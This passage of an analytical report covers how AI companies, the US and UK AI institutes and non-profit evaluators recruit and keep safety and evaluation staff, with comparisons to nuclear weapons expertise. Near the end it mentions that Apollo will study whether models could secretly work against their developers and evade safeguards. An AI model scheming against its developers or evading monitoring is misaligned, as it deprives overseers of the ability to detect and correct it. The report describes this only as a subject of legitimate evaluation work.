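Leike joined Anthropic the month he left OpenAI, for what sounded like almost the same job. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, saw his move as a sign that a reputation for safety was starting to help companies recruit. Schulman followed him in August. These moves were more a transfer within the field than a loss to it, and Anthropic may have gained as much as OpenAI lost.

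Not all the moves were clearly into safety work. After about six months at Anthropic, Schulman joined Thinking Machines Lab, a general AI start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI until November 2024, joined it too. Either of them may have continued to work on safety there.

A good reputation can also raise expectations. According to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 partly because of its reputation for putting safety first. He left within the year. Besley and Ghatak's model implies that a company that attracts people who care strongly about its mission loses more if they stop believing in it.

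Lazzaro's argument is based on a few well-known people, and at least as much evidence suggests that AI researchers change jobs for money. Experienced researchers could reportedly earn packages of up to $10 million in 2024, and Meta later offered some people hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In January 2026, three founding members of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI, and at least two other researchers were reportedly leaving. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff, who said the departures had more to do with money than anything else. The start-up may also have lacked enough chips for its researchers and a clear product plan.

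These were general AI researchers, so their choices may not be typical of safety staff. But safety specialists often have the same skills, and Becker's reasoning suggests that other employers will bid for them. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion only six months earlier, so even generous funding may not keep people when several richer employers want them.

### Growth by reassignment

A company can also add people to its safety teams while others are leaving. Shortly after its stock market debut on 19 November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It also reassigned more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Despite his criticism, Zarkesh gave the company a great deal of credit for moving researchers from building more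 capable models to safety.

Anthropic had already moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August. That work can make a company safer, and protecting a model from theft matters a great deal if the model is dangerous. But keeping a service running or protecting customers' data is different from finding out whether a model would deceive its users. Counting all 250 people as safety and evaluation staff would exaggerate the growth in that specialty.

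Reassigning staff to safety work also lowers the share of experienced people, as rapid hiring did at the weapons laboratories. If a safety group of 100 people, 80 of them experienced, takes in 100 colleagues who need a year to learn the work, the experienced share falls from 80% to 40% even if nobody leaves. People who have built models may learn quickly, so the dip could be short. It is more important, and also uncertain, whether they will still be working on safety in two years, since a company that can move 100 people into safety work in a month can move them out just as easily.

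### The missing denominator

We can't tell from most of these accounts whether safety staff leave at a higher rate than other staff, because they give the number who left but not the number employed. Suppose a company employs 100 safety specialists and 900 other researchers and engineers, and 10% of each group leaves in a year. If journalists write about all 10 safety specialists who left but only 10 of the 90 others, half of the departures in the news will be from safety, although safety specialists are only a tenth of the staff.

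The number of resignations can rise while retention improves. If a company loses 10 of its 100 safety staff one year, then doubles the team to 200 and loses 14 the next, readers will hear of 40% more resignations even though the departure rate has fallen from 10% to 7%.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimates that the people working on AI safety at the leading companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries about 300 passengers, so if 10% left in an ordinary year, there would be 30 departures. Only a handful of resignations from safety teams made headlines in 2026. It seems much more likely that most departures go unnoticed outside the companies than that safety staff hardly ever leave.

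Kokotajlo's count is the main exception, because he gave the size of the group and the number who remained. It is good evidence that OpenAI lost safety staff at an unusual rate in 2024, but people asked him about that group because so many of its members had left. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for a safety team that was doing well, or for the same team in 2025 or 2026. Balesni and Korbak joined OpenAI after the departures he described, which shows that the company could still recruit safety researchers with good reputations, but they became widely known only when it fired them.

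Investors' occasional estimates of company-wide retention at AI companies are of little use for measuring departures from safety teams, because safety specialists are a small part of the workforce. A company could lose half of them in a year and its overall retention would barely change.

A usable measure would start with a list of everyone doing safety work at a company on a particular date, based on what they do rather than their team's name. Otherwise the end of Superalignment would look like the loss of the whole team, even though some of its members continued similar work elsewhere in OpenAI. A year later, someone would check who on the list was still doing safety work at the company, who had moved to other work there, who had resigned and whom the company had dismissed. Tracking where the leavers went next would show how many the field had lost. Benton would count as a departure from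 Anthropic but not as a loss to safety work, and Coxon would not be on the list.

The measure would also need to compare safety staff with other technical staff of similar seniority at the same company over the same months. This is particularly important after a company goes public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Once their shares are easier to sell, employees can afford to quit, so many safety staff might leave for reasons unrelated to how the company treats safety. If product engineers were leaving just as quickly, money would be the more likely explanation.

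Even with perfect records, a small team's departure rate in a single year could be misleading. A team of 30 with a true departure rate of 10% will lose three people in an average year, but it has about a 7% chance of losing six or more through luck alone. If ten companies each had such a team, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one appeared to have doubled its departure rate in any given year. Researchers would need several years of figures, or several companies willing to share theirs, to distinguish a team that people had reason to leave from one that had been unlucky.

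## Government institutes and non-profit evaluators of AI

Safety researchers at AI companies may doubt their employer's priorities, but they rarely have to worry about whether it can pay them. Public institutes and non-profit evaluators generally pay less, and legislators or donors can withdraw their funding. They also depend on companies for access to new models, so their staff could remain employed but have no new models to test. If insecurity drives specialists away, these employers should lose them first. The United States is the harshest test of this so far. Since early 2025, the staff of its AI institute have faced threatened dismissals, a new mission, two name changes and a succession of directors.

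### Threatened and actual dismissals

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The administration placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute's job was to assess AI risks and publish ways to test for them.

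In February 2025 the Trump administration prepared to dismiss NIST's probationary employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the plan would gut NIST's AI Safety Institute, which had just lost its director. Fortune (2025) described the institute as "effectively done for". The plan covered 497 people, or about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some had already received verbal notice, but that officials had not settled the final number.

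In early March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 people. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reports that NIST had hired 42 of them under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that supports semiconductor manufacturing. None of the 73 were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). The dismissals were about 15% of the number planned and apparently did not include the people who tested AI models.

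Commentators who wrote before March overestimated the damage. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) described the potential loss as 500 AI experts and compared it with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. But many of NIST's probationary staff worked on semiconductors, so even the full plan would not have removed 500 AI experts. Frazier also worried that experts considering government work would hesitate because the jobs no longer looked secure. The threat of dismissals alone could have that effect, however many people the government dismissed.

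By early 2026, NIST had lost more than 700 positions in about a year, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Only 73 of these losses were dismissals. About 80 more people had accepted the government's offer to keep paying them for some months if they resigned, APS News (2026) reported. The other 550 or so must have left in other ways, such as retiring, finding another job or reaching the end of a contract.

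More people left NIST than the administration had planned to dismiss, even though most of those dismissals never happened. Some may have left because they feared losing their jobs, but others would have left anyway. If 8% of staff leave in an ordinary year, for instance, an agency of 3,400 loses about 270 people. Still others may have disliked the administration's policies or expected NIST's budget to shrink. The total doesn't show how many people left for each reason.

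The total also doesn't show how many people left the AI institute. The closest figure is for NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does other work on AI and computer security. It lost about 89 people and had 289 afterward, so about a quarter of its staff left, if it hired nobody in the meantime.

One of the laboratory's programmes checks that encryption products meet federal standards. Its manager, David Hawes, told CyberScoop that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, "in spite of the loss". He thought it would have fallen further if the staff had stayed. Much of the improvement may have come before the departures, but the programme was also starting to automate work that had required junior staff to read hundreds of pages of documents. Testing programmes with a lot of routine work may be harmed less by losing staff than a warhead design group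 would be.

### A new mission and an empty post

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a change of direction, and the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new centre as "pro-innovation, pro-science". But it stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025), and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its main role was more or less the same. Staff would still test models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses.

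The official priorities did change, however. By March 2026, the list that NIST (2026) gave its advisers began with helping AI spread through the American economy. The other priorities were promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure use of AI and protecting it from adversaries. Someone who joined to test whether a model could help build a weapon could probably still do so, but might feel less committed to an organisation with these goals. In Besley and Ghatak's model, weaker commitment would make her easier for a company to hire.

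There is no public count of how many people left for this reason, but the centre kept recruiting. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers. A year after the name change, the centre's technical staff still had a reputation as some of the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. They included Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. His presence shows that a change of mission does not drive everyone out, but it is weak evidence about colleagues with less freedom to choose their own work.

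The centre had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and removed him four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was on bad terms. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a Commerce official saying only that the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still joining.

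His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. In July, three months after Fall started, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that he had resigned (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

By then the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The three would stay in the field and might gain influence, but the centre, which had only a few dozen staff, would lose them.

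### More money but little influence

Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before. That was less than a fifth of the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer estimated that the centre had about $15 million available in 2026, because it also had a $10 million loan from another federal fund, spread over two years.

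The centre's funding has therefore been small but steady, and both parties want to increase it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration requested an increase to $28 million for 2027, even as it proposed cutting funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to make the centre permanent, thought it would eventually need about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The table lists the main figures.

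| Source of the figure | Amount for a year | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, for each of 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | Approved |
| Congress, plus half of the loan | $15 million | Available in 2026 |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | Approved by a House committee |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $28 million | Before Congress |
| Obernolte's own estimate of the need | $100 million | He proposed it, then withdrew the amendment |

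Only the first two rows show money that the centre could spend. If Obernolte's bill becomes law, it will set a spending target, but Congress will still have to provide the money. A researcher considering a job there in 2026 could reasonably expect the centre to survive but could not count on it growing.

She might worry more about whether anyone would use her work. The centre tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to it, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on that decision. Senior officials and advisers close to the president had the most influence. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

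Gailmard and Patty's model implies that experts in this position should leave, even if their budget is about to double. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre "has experienced departures", but doesn't give the number or the reasons. It is also too early to count people who began looking for another job after the ban on publishing.

The move towards the White House could reduce the problem or make it worse. Staff might find it easier to get their results to decision-makers. Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might instead alter or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology non-profit, questioned what role government testers would have if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outside evaluators. This could threaten the programme's stability, since companies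 could take over the centre's work even while Congress continued to fund it.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the centre struggled to hire because evaluation experts could easily earn more elsewhere. He wanted to bring them in for "tours of duty". This may attract people who don't want to give up a company salary for long, but it also means that staff will regularly leave. If the work takes one year to learn, half of the staff will be learners at any time with two-year tours, compared with a quarter with four-year tours. Short tours therefore suit people who can already do most of the job when they arrive.

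### Britain's larger institute

Britain also founded its institute in November 2023. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2026, reported that it had roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government backing. Mint's *AI oversight* gives its annual budget as about £66 million (about $88 million). Transformer estimated that the British institute had almost six times as much funding as the American centre and more than three times as many staff, which would mean the American centre had at most about 30 people.

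According to its website, Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it depends on a minister's budget much as its American counterpart does. But the British government has given its institute more money for longer, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. So it is hard to know whether people join for the secure funding, the influence or the work itself.

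Like the Americans, the British renamed their institute in 2025. They replaced "Safety" with "Security" and put more emphasis on crime and national security. There was no obvious exodus of staff. A year later the institute was still recruiting able people and finding serious weaknesses in every leading model it tested. Since September 2025 it had also had an interim director, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. So a new name and a temporary director do not by themselves ruin a technical organisation. The American staff faced both, but also threatened dismissals and a ban on publishing.

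Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models, but had credited the American centre with none. This difference may have causes other than the American centre's troubles. The British institute has three times the staff, so it should find more problems, and the companies' published documents may not mention everything that government testers told them. The American centre cannot easily correct any misleading impression of its work while it isn't allowed to publish.

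The British institute's weak point is its access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share them. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days.

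Testers do not forget how to test a model in 17 days without access. If access stopped for a year or two, though, the institute could end up like the submarine designers at Barrow, who had kept their jobs but had nothing new to design. Its testers could practise on models that anyone can download, but according to the AI Security Institute, the leading ones had the hacking abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. This practice would preserve most of their skills, but people who had joined to examine the newest systems might leave for a company or an evaluator that still had access to them.

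Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute rely less on early access by supporting British evaluation firms and developing new research, such as ways to trace what AI agents have done. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its "most critical asset". A wider remit might protect the institute's budget, but it could also shrink the specialty by moving evaluators away from testing, even if none of them resigned.

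The institute has already made evaluation skills easier to move between employers. It publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running tests on models, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Someone who learns Inspect in London can start work sooner at a non-profit in California. New hires across the field become competent faster, so each departure does less damage. Inspect also gives the institute's staff more employers to move to, as Becker would expect of general training.

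### When a donor disappears

Non-profit evaluators don't need a legislature to approve their budgets, but many depend on a few donors. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund shows the danger. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund in February 2022, and it quickly became a major funder of AI safety and other work on large-scale risks. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

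Grantees who had already received their money also risked losing it, because FTX's customers and creditors might have a claim to it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded and where METR began as a project, announced that it would return a $1.25 million grant. An established organisation could survive such a loss by spending its reserves or asking another donor, but a researcher living on a one-year grant might have neither reserves nor an employer.

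Another large donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invited affected grantees to apply to it instead. This must have kept some people in the field, but it also made the field more dependent on that donor. Even Transformer, the news outlet that reported on CAISI's difficulties, names Coefficient Giving as its main funder.

Nobody seems to have counted how many grantees left the field because FTX collapsed. Such a count would have to include people whose projects were about to start, since they would not be on any organisation's staff list. The collapse is good evidence that donor funding can vanish within days, but it can't be used to estimate how many specialists leave when that happens.

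Having several donors makes an evaluator's funding more stable, as long as they don't all get into trouble at once. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year. An evaluator that gets most of its money from one donor has a 10% chance of losing most of its income that year. If it gets equal shares from five donors, it loses more than half only if at least three withdraw, which has about a 1% chance of happening if they decide independently. But if all five made their fortunes from shares in AI companies, a fall in the stock market could make several withdraw together, and the chance could rise back towards 10%.

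An evaluator could also sell its services. Britain already has commercial evaluators, including Apollo Research and Faculty AI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and American legislators have drafted a proposal to make AI companies hire licensed auditors. The evaluator would then risk losing customers instead of donors. The Associated Press noted that the leading AI companies can currently restrict an evaluator's access or stop using its services. Staff might therefore hesitate to report findings the customer wouldn't like, and this loss of independence could make the job less attractive to the people who care most about the results.

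Job insecurity has not stopped people from applying to AI safety organisations. Recruiters describe hundreds of applications for a single post, yet some posts stay open for months, perhaps because recruiters are too cautious or applicants lack the right experience. A shortage of willing newcomers is not the main difficulty. However, many of these posts are in operations or management, and there may be far fewer applicants who can design a test for a danger that nobody has measured.

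### What a public salary costs

Evaluators give up pay when they work for a public institute. In a hypothetical example, an experienced evaluator could earn $500,000 a year at an AI company, $300,000 at a non-profit and $175,000 at a public institute. These figures leave out company shares, which could widen the gap a great deal.

A two-year tour at the public institute would then cost the evaluator $650,000 compared with staying at the company, and two years at the non-profit would cost her $400,000. In Gailmard and Patty's terms, she will choose the public job over the company only if the chance to influence how governments handle AI is worth at least $325,000 a year to her. It probably won't be worth that much if senior officials ignore her results.

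The institutes couldn't easily close the pay gap themselves. Paying 30 staff $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, 50% more than the American centre's annual grant from Congress. Paying them $175,000 each would cost $5.25 million, leaving some money for computers and travel. The British institute could in principle pay 100 people $500,000 each and have more than 40% of its annual budget left. But it would have much less for computing power and research grants, and ministers might struggle to justify the salaries to other civil servants.

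On these numbers, a raise of $25,000 would make little difference to someone who cares mainly about money, since a company would still offer $300,000 more. It could matter to someone who wants the public job but has children or a mortgage. An institute that can't match company pay may lose fewer people if it pays them enough to live comfortably.

### People who took the lower salary

Money alone does not explain where evaluators work, since several have left companies for public institutes or non-profits, or chosen an institute over a company. Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him. Christiano went from OpenAI to a non-profit and then to the government. Benton and Brundage also moved from companies to non-profits. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards at the British institute, went there after Harvard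 instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The Indian Express reports that some of his colleagues came from technology companies.

These cases show that money doesn't explain every move, but it could plausibly still explain most of them. Journalists are more likely to notice a researcher who gives up a large salary for public service than the ones who never consider it. A fair test would count moves in both directions between companies and institutes over the same period.

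Some people may also accept low pay now to earn more later. Davies was 25 in May 2026, and few employers would let someone that age lead attacks on every leading AI model. Becker would call this experience general training. If Davies later joined a company at several times his salary, that would not mean he had disliked the institute or worried about its funding.

This explanation fits Christiano less well, because he already had an international reputation when he joined the government. He could presumably have earned far more at a company, yet he stayed through the threatened dismissals and the first name change. He may have thought his influence there was worth the lower pay, or already earned enough not to need more.

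Burns was also willing to take the public job, and he did not lose it over pay. If the Washington Post's account is correct, his experience at Anthropic counted against him. An institute that rejects people for having worked at an AI company will struggle to recruit experienced evaluators at any salary, because so many of them learned the work at these companies.

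## What has been tried, and what would carry over to AI

In 1999 the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise made 12 recommendations for recruiting and keeping the people who look after American warheads. Nine years later the Defense Science Board graded progress on each.

| Recommendation in 1999 | Grade in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Reinforce the national commitment to the mission | Weak |
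| Complete a long-term plan for extending the life of warheads | Slow implementation |
| Strengthen ties between the Energy and Defense departments | Improved |
| Coordinate the laboratories better | Improved |
| Modernise the production plants and use them efficiently | Progress |
| Set clear lines of authority in the Energy Department | Mixed results |
| Plan how to replace essential staff | Progress |
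| Give contractors more freedom over pay and benefits | No change |
| Expand training and career planning | Progress |
| Make more use of former staff | Improved |
| Create a permanent advisory committee | Not done |
| Strengthen congressional oversight | Not improved |

The six recommendations that lagged all needed Congress, the president or the Energy Department to act, while the sites could do much of the rest themselves. Despite the better grade for replacing staff, the board found no evidence that either department had the long-term plan the commission wanted for passing expertise to a new generation. GAO had praised the sites' own workforce planning in its 2005 audit. Both findings may be right, since each of the eight sites can plan its own hiring without anyone planning for the whole complex.

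The grades measure whether officials followed the advice, not whether doing so kept anyone in a job. Nobody seems to have measured retention for most of the remedies.

### Promises from leaders and legislators

The commission wanted the president and Congress to assure staff that their mission was vital and would remain so for decades. A specialist who believes this has more reason to spend years learning a narrow skill. But President Clinton had already called a safe and reliable stockpile "a supreme national interest" in August 1995, and three years later the commission still found a high degree of scepticism among staff. The speech may have reduced that scepticism, but evidently not enough. The 2008 board concluded that staff needed to see strong leadership and meaningful work as well.

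A promise is more convincing if it comes with money. The government's plan for maintaining warheads without tests assumed about $4.5 billion a year for ten years, but Congress had approved only the first year's money, slightly less than the department requested. The commission asked Congress to make funding for later years more certain, partly because scientists needed computers and instruments that took several years to buy. The board made much the same request in 2008. Multi-year funding therefore remained a recommendation, so there is no evidence from the nuclear complex of how many people it would have kept.

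### Staying in practice

The board had more confidence in steady, real work, which it called "the only validated mechanism" for sustaining unique skills, though it cited no trial or comparison as evidence of validation. It reasoned that people designing a new weapon must weigh risks that people maintaining an old one never face, because earlier designers settled them decades ago. The board therefore recommended that the laboratories explore new designs and build prototypes without committing to produce them. It also wanted more independent re-examinations of existing warheads, like the one the laboratories had done on the W76.

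The cases of the British submarine designers at Barrow and the makers of Fogbank support the board's view that skills fade when the work stops, but they are weaker evidence that interesting work keeps people from resigning. Managers at the nuclear sites told GAO that challenging work was their best argument when recruiting. The laboratories could spend up to 6% of their budgets on basic research, and the plants up to 2%, and officials said this helped them keep staff. GAO did not compare departures before and after the sites had this money.

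At the Nevada Test Site, engineers kept up some of their testing skills through experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The commission warned that these experiments did not exercise every skill a real test would need.

Designing new warheads might keep designers sharp, but it might also encourage other countries to build more weapons. Even people who accepted the board's argument did not act on it consistently. In the 15 years before 2008, the complex completed only one major programme to extend the life of a warhead.

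### Pay, promotion and recruitment

The commission wanted contractors to be free to raise pay without asking the Energy Department about each case. The board had seen no change by 2008, although GAO described at least one quick decision. In July 2000 Los Alamos reported that its computer scientists were leaving at twice the rate of other staff. The next month NNSA let the laboratory raise their base salaries and offer hiring bonuses, but refused to pay relocation benefits.

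This is the nuclear case that most resembles AI evaluation, because computer scientists could easily take their skills to other employers. GAO did not report whether fewer of them left afterwards. It did report low departure rates for the whole complex, but every site combined several remedies, so we cannot tell from those rates which one worked.

A retention bonus is expensive because most of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose a team of 30 loses six people a year, and a $50,000 bonus for everyone who stays reduces this to three. The employer pays 27 bonuses, or $1.35 million, to keep three extra people. That is $450,000 per extra person, which may be worthwhile for a specialist who takes five years to replace but not for one who takes a few months. Some of the three may also leave as soon as they collect the bonus.

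The Pantex plant kept paying employees who returned to university full time if they agreed to work at the plant for a set period afterwards. Such an agreement partly solves Becker's problem that an employer can pay for general training and then lose the trained worker to another employer.

A technical career ladder lets experts gain pay and rank without leaving technical work for management. The commission found that many staff didn't know of any plan for their careers, and recommended better planning and regular feedback. At Savannah River, scientists and engineers who reached a certain level had to mentor newer staff to be promoted further. This gave them a reason to pass on what they knew, but GAO gave no figures on whether they stayed longer or taught well.

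The sites measured recruitment better than retention. Sandia offered about 1,200 internships a year and generally hired about 15% of its interns. Between 1998 and 2004, Livermore appointed 15 people to a postdoctoral fellowship and later hired six of them permanently. It also hired about 40 others it had noticed among the applicants, so the fellowship was more useful for finding people than for employing them. These numbers don't show how many of the people hired would have joined anyway or how long they stayed.

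### Using experts after they leave

The commission also proposed a reserve of former weapons staff. Members would keep their security clearances and return for a week or two each year to do real work alongside current employees. The government would pay them for that time and for being available in an emergency. Some members could hold other jobs at the same laboratory.

The board noted greater use of former staff by 2008 but did not say that anyone had created the reserve. Retirees were already helping to train newcomers. Some employees had complained to the commission that retirees too often wanted to do the work themselves, which would leave newcomers with less practice.

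Even earlier, in December 1993, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, issued Recommendation 93-6 on maintaining access to nuclear weapons expertise. According to the list of letters in the Department of Energy's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise*, the department accepted the recommendation within two months. Its work included a knowledge preservation programme at Oak Ridge. The department proposed closing the matter in December 1996, but the board disagreed and only agreed to close it in April 1999.

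That agreement shows that the safety board eventually accepted the department's work, but not that a new engineer could use the records to do a job safely. A better test would be to give newcomers the records without access to the experts who made them, and see what the newcomers could do.

Livermore filmed interviews with retired staff, and experienced people there reanalysed old nuclear tests with newer colleagues. Managers said some of these exercises produced new insights. Working together seems more promising than an archive alone, because a newcomer can ask questions.

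Formal courses had a similar problem with measurement. In 1999 the commission found that new training programmes at Los Alamos and Sandia had no agreed measures of success. By 2004 the Los Alamos programme took three years, and officials there compared it to earning a doctorate. GAO did not report whether the programme's graduates made better judgements or stayed longer than other designers.

### How AI work differs

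The nuclear remedies were meant for a programme that had shrunk sharply and whose rarest skills almost no other employer wanted. The table compares that programme with AI evaluation in 2026. Its entries on how the remedies would be affected are judgements, since nobody has tested the remedies in both fields.

| Difference | Nuclear weapons | AI evaluation | Effect on remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Very few | Companies, institutes and non-profits | Shared training helps more; promises from one employer matter less |
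| Outside pay | Modest for the narrowest skills | Very high | Influence and special pay matter more; small bonuses matter less |
| Time to competence | Two to five years or more | Perhaps one or two years for routine tests | Faster hiring helps more; long-service rewards matter less |
| How fast skills go out of date | Slowly | Quickly | Access to new models helps more; reserves and recordings help less |
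| Secrecy | Security clearances | Mainly trade secrets | Rights to publish and share findings matter more |
| Industry | Shrinking, then steady | Growing fast | A protected share of resources matters more than promises of survival |
| Leavers' skills | Often lost to the field | Often go to a rival | Keeping people in the field matters more than keeping them in one job |

Outdated skills would be a particular problem for a reserve. Suppose half of a warhead designer's knowledge goes out of date every 20 years, and half of an AI evaluator's every two. After four years away, about 87% of the designer's knowledge would still be current, but only 25% of the evaluator's. These rates are invented, but the Livermore engineers who studied old tests were dealing with warheads that would remain in service, while an evaluator who left in 2022 would have worked on models that few people still use.

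Evaluation also has fewer settled methods to teach. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who studies AI evaluation, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people hadn't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A safety organisation should still write down its methods, but it would probably gain more from having experienced people develop new tests together than from keeping a large archive of old ones.

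Companies keep releasing new AI models, so evaluators have enough work without anyone inventing projects for them. They do need access to those models, enough computing power to study them and a reasonable chance that someone will act on the results.

### Proposals for AI employers

Guaranteed computing power is the closest AI counterpart to the board's steady work. OpenAI's disputed pledge to its Superalignment team shows why the wording of a guarantee matters. If a company sets aside a fifth of its current computing power and its total then doubles every year, the safety team's share will fall to 2.5% after three years. A useful guarantee would fix a share of each year's total, set a deadline for providing it and let an outsider check the figures. No AI company appears to have made such a guarantee.

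According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That is long enough for a researcher to plan around. But the companies could spend much of the money on security or consulting, and they could abandon an expected investment more easily than a contractual one.

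A reporting line outside product management would protect safety staff from managers whose main concern is releasing a product on time. NASA's safety offices, which depended on money from the programmes they oversaw, show why the safety budget must also come from outside product management. They also show the limits of a separate office, since a safety team that reports to the board of directors may still learn about a problem too late if it never talks to the engineers. The team needs daily access to the engineers and the authority to delay a release.

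Gailmard and Patty's model implies that such authority should help keep experts who care about the outcome, but no published study compares departures from teams with and without independent reporting lines.

Multi-year public funding would help government institutes more than rich companies. It could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend four years developing a test for a danger that nobody can yet measure, though it would do little for someone who comes for a two-year tour and learns the job in months. Britain has come closer to providing such funding than the United States has.

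Special pay authority lets a public institute pay more than normal government salaries for scarce skills. The speed of the decision at Los Alamos is a useful precedent, because an evaluator with another offer won't wait a year for an answer. These salaries would still be far below what companies offer, so an institute should reserve them for posts it cannot fill otherwise. To learn more about the results than GAO did, it would also need to record who accepts, who refuses and how long people stay.

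Protecting staff who speak out costs little and does not depend on the next budget. A 2025 California law bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to managers or the authorities, but it may not protect a private conversation with an outside researcher. Two of the researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

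An AI researcher who loses her job can usually find another, so the protection may matter less to her income than to a warhead designer's. But it lets her raise a problem while she still has access to the evidence. That should keep some people from resigning, if managers respond to the problems they raise.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month the leading American AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. These arrangements were mainly meant to check the companies' safety work, but they could also affect where specialists choose to work.

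Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

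Anthropic withholds the design of its models partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of the six-person embedded team. This makes leaks less likely, but colleagues learn less from the team, and METR could lose much of what it knows about Anthropic if two or three of the six left.

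OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

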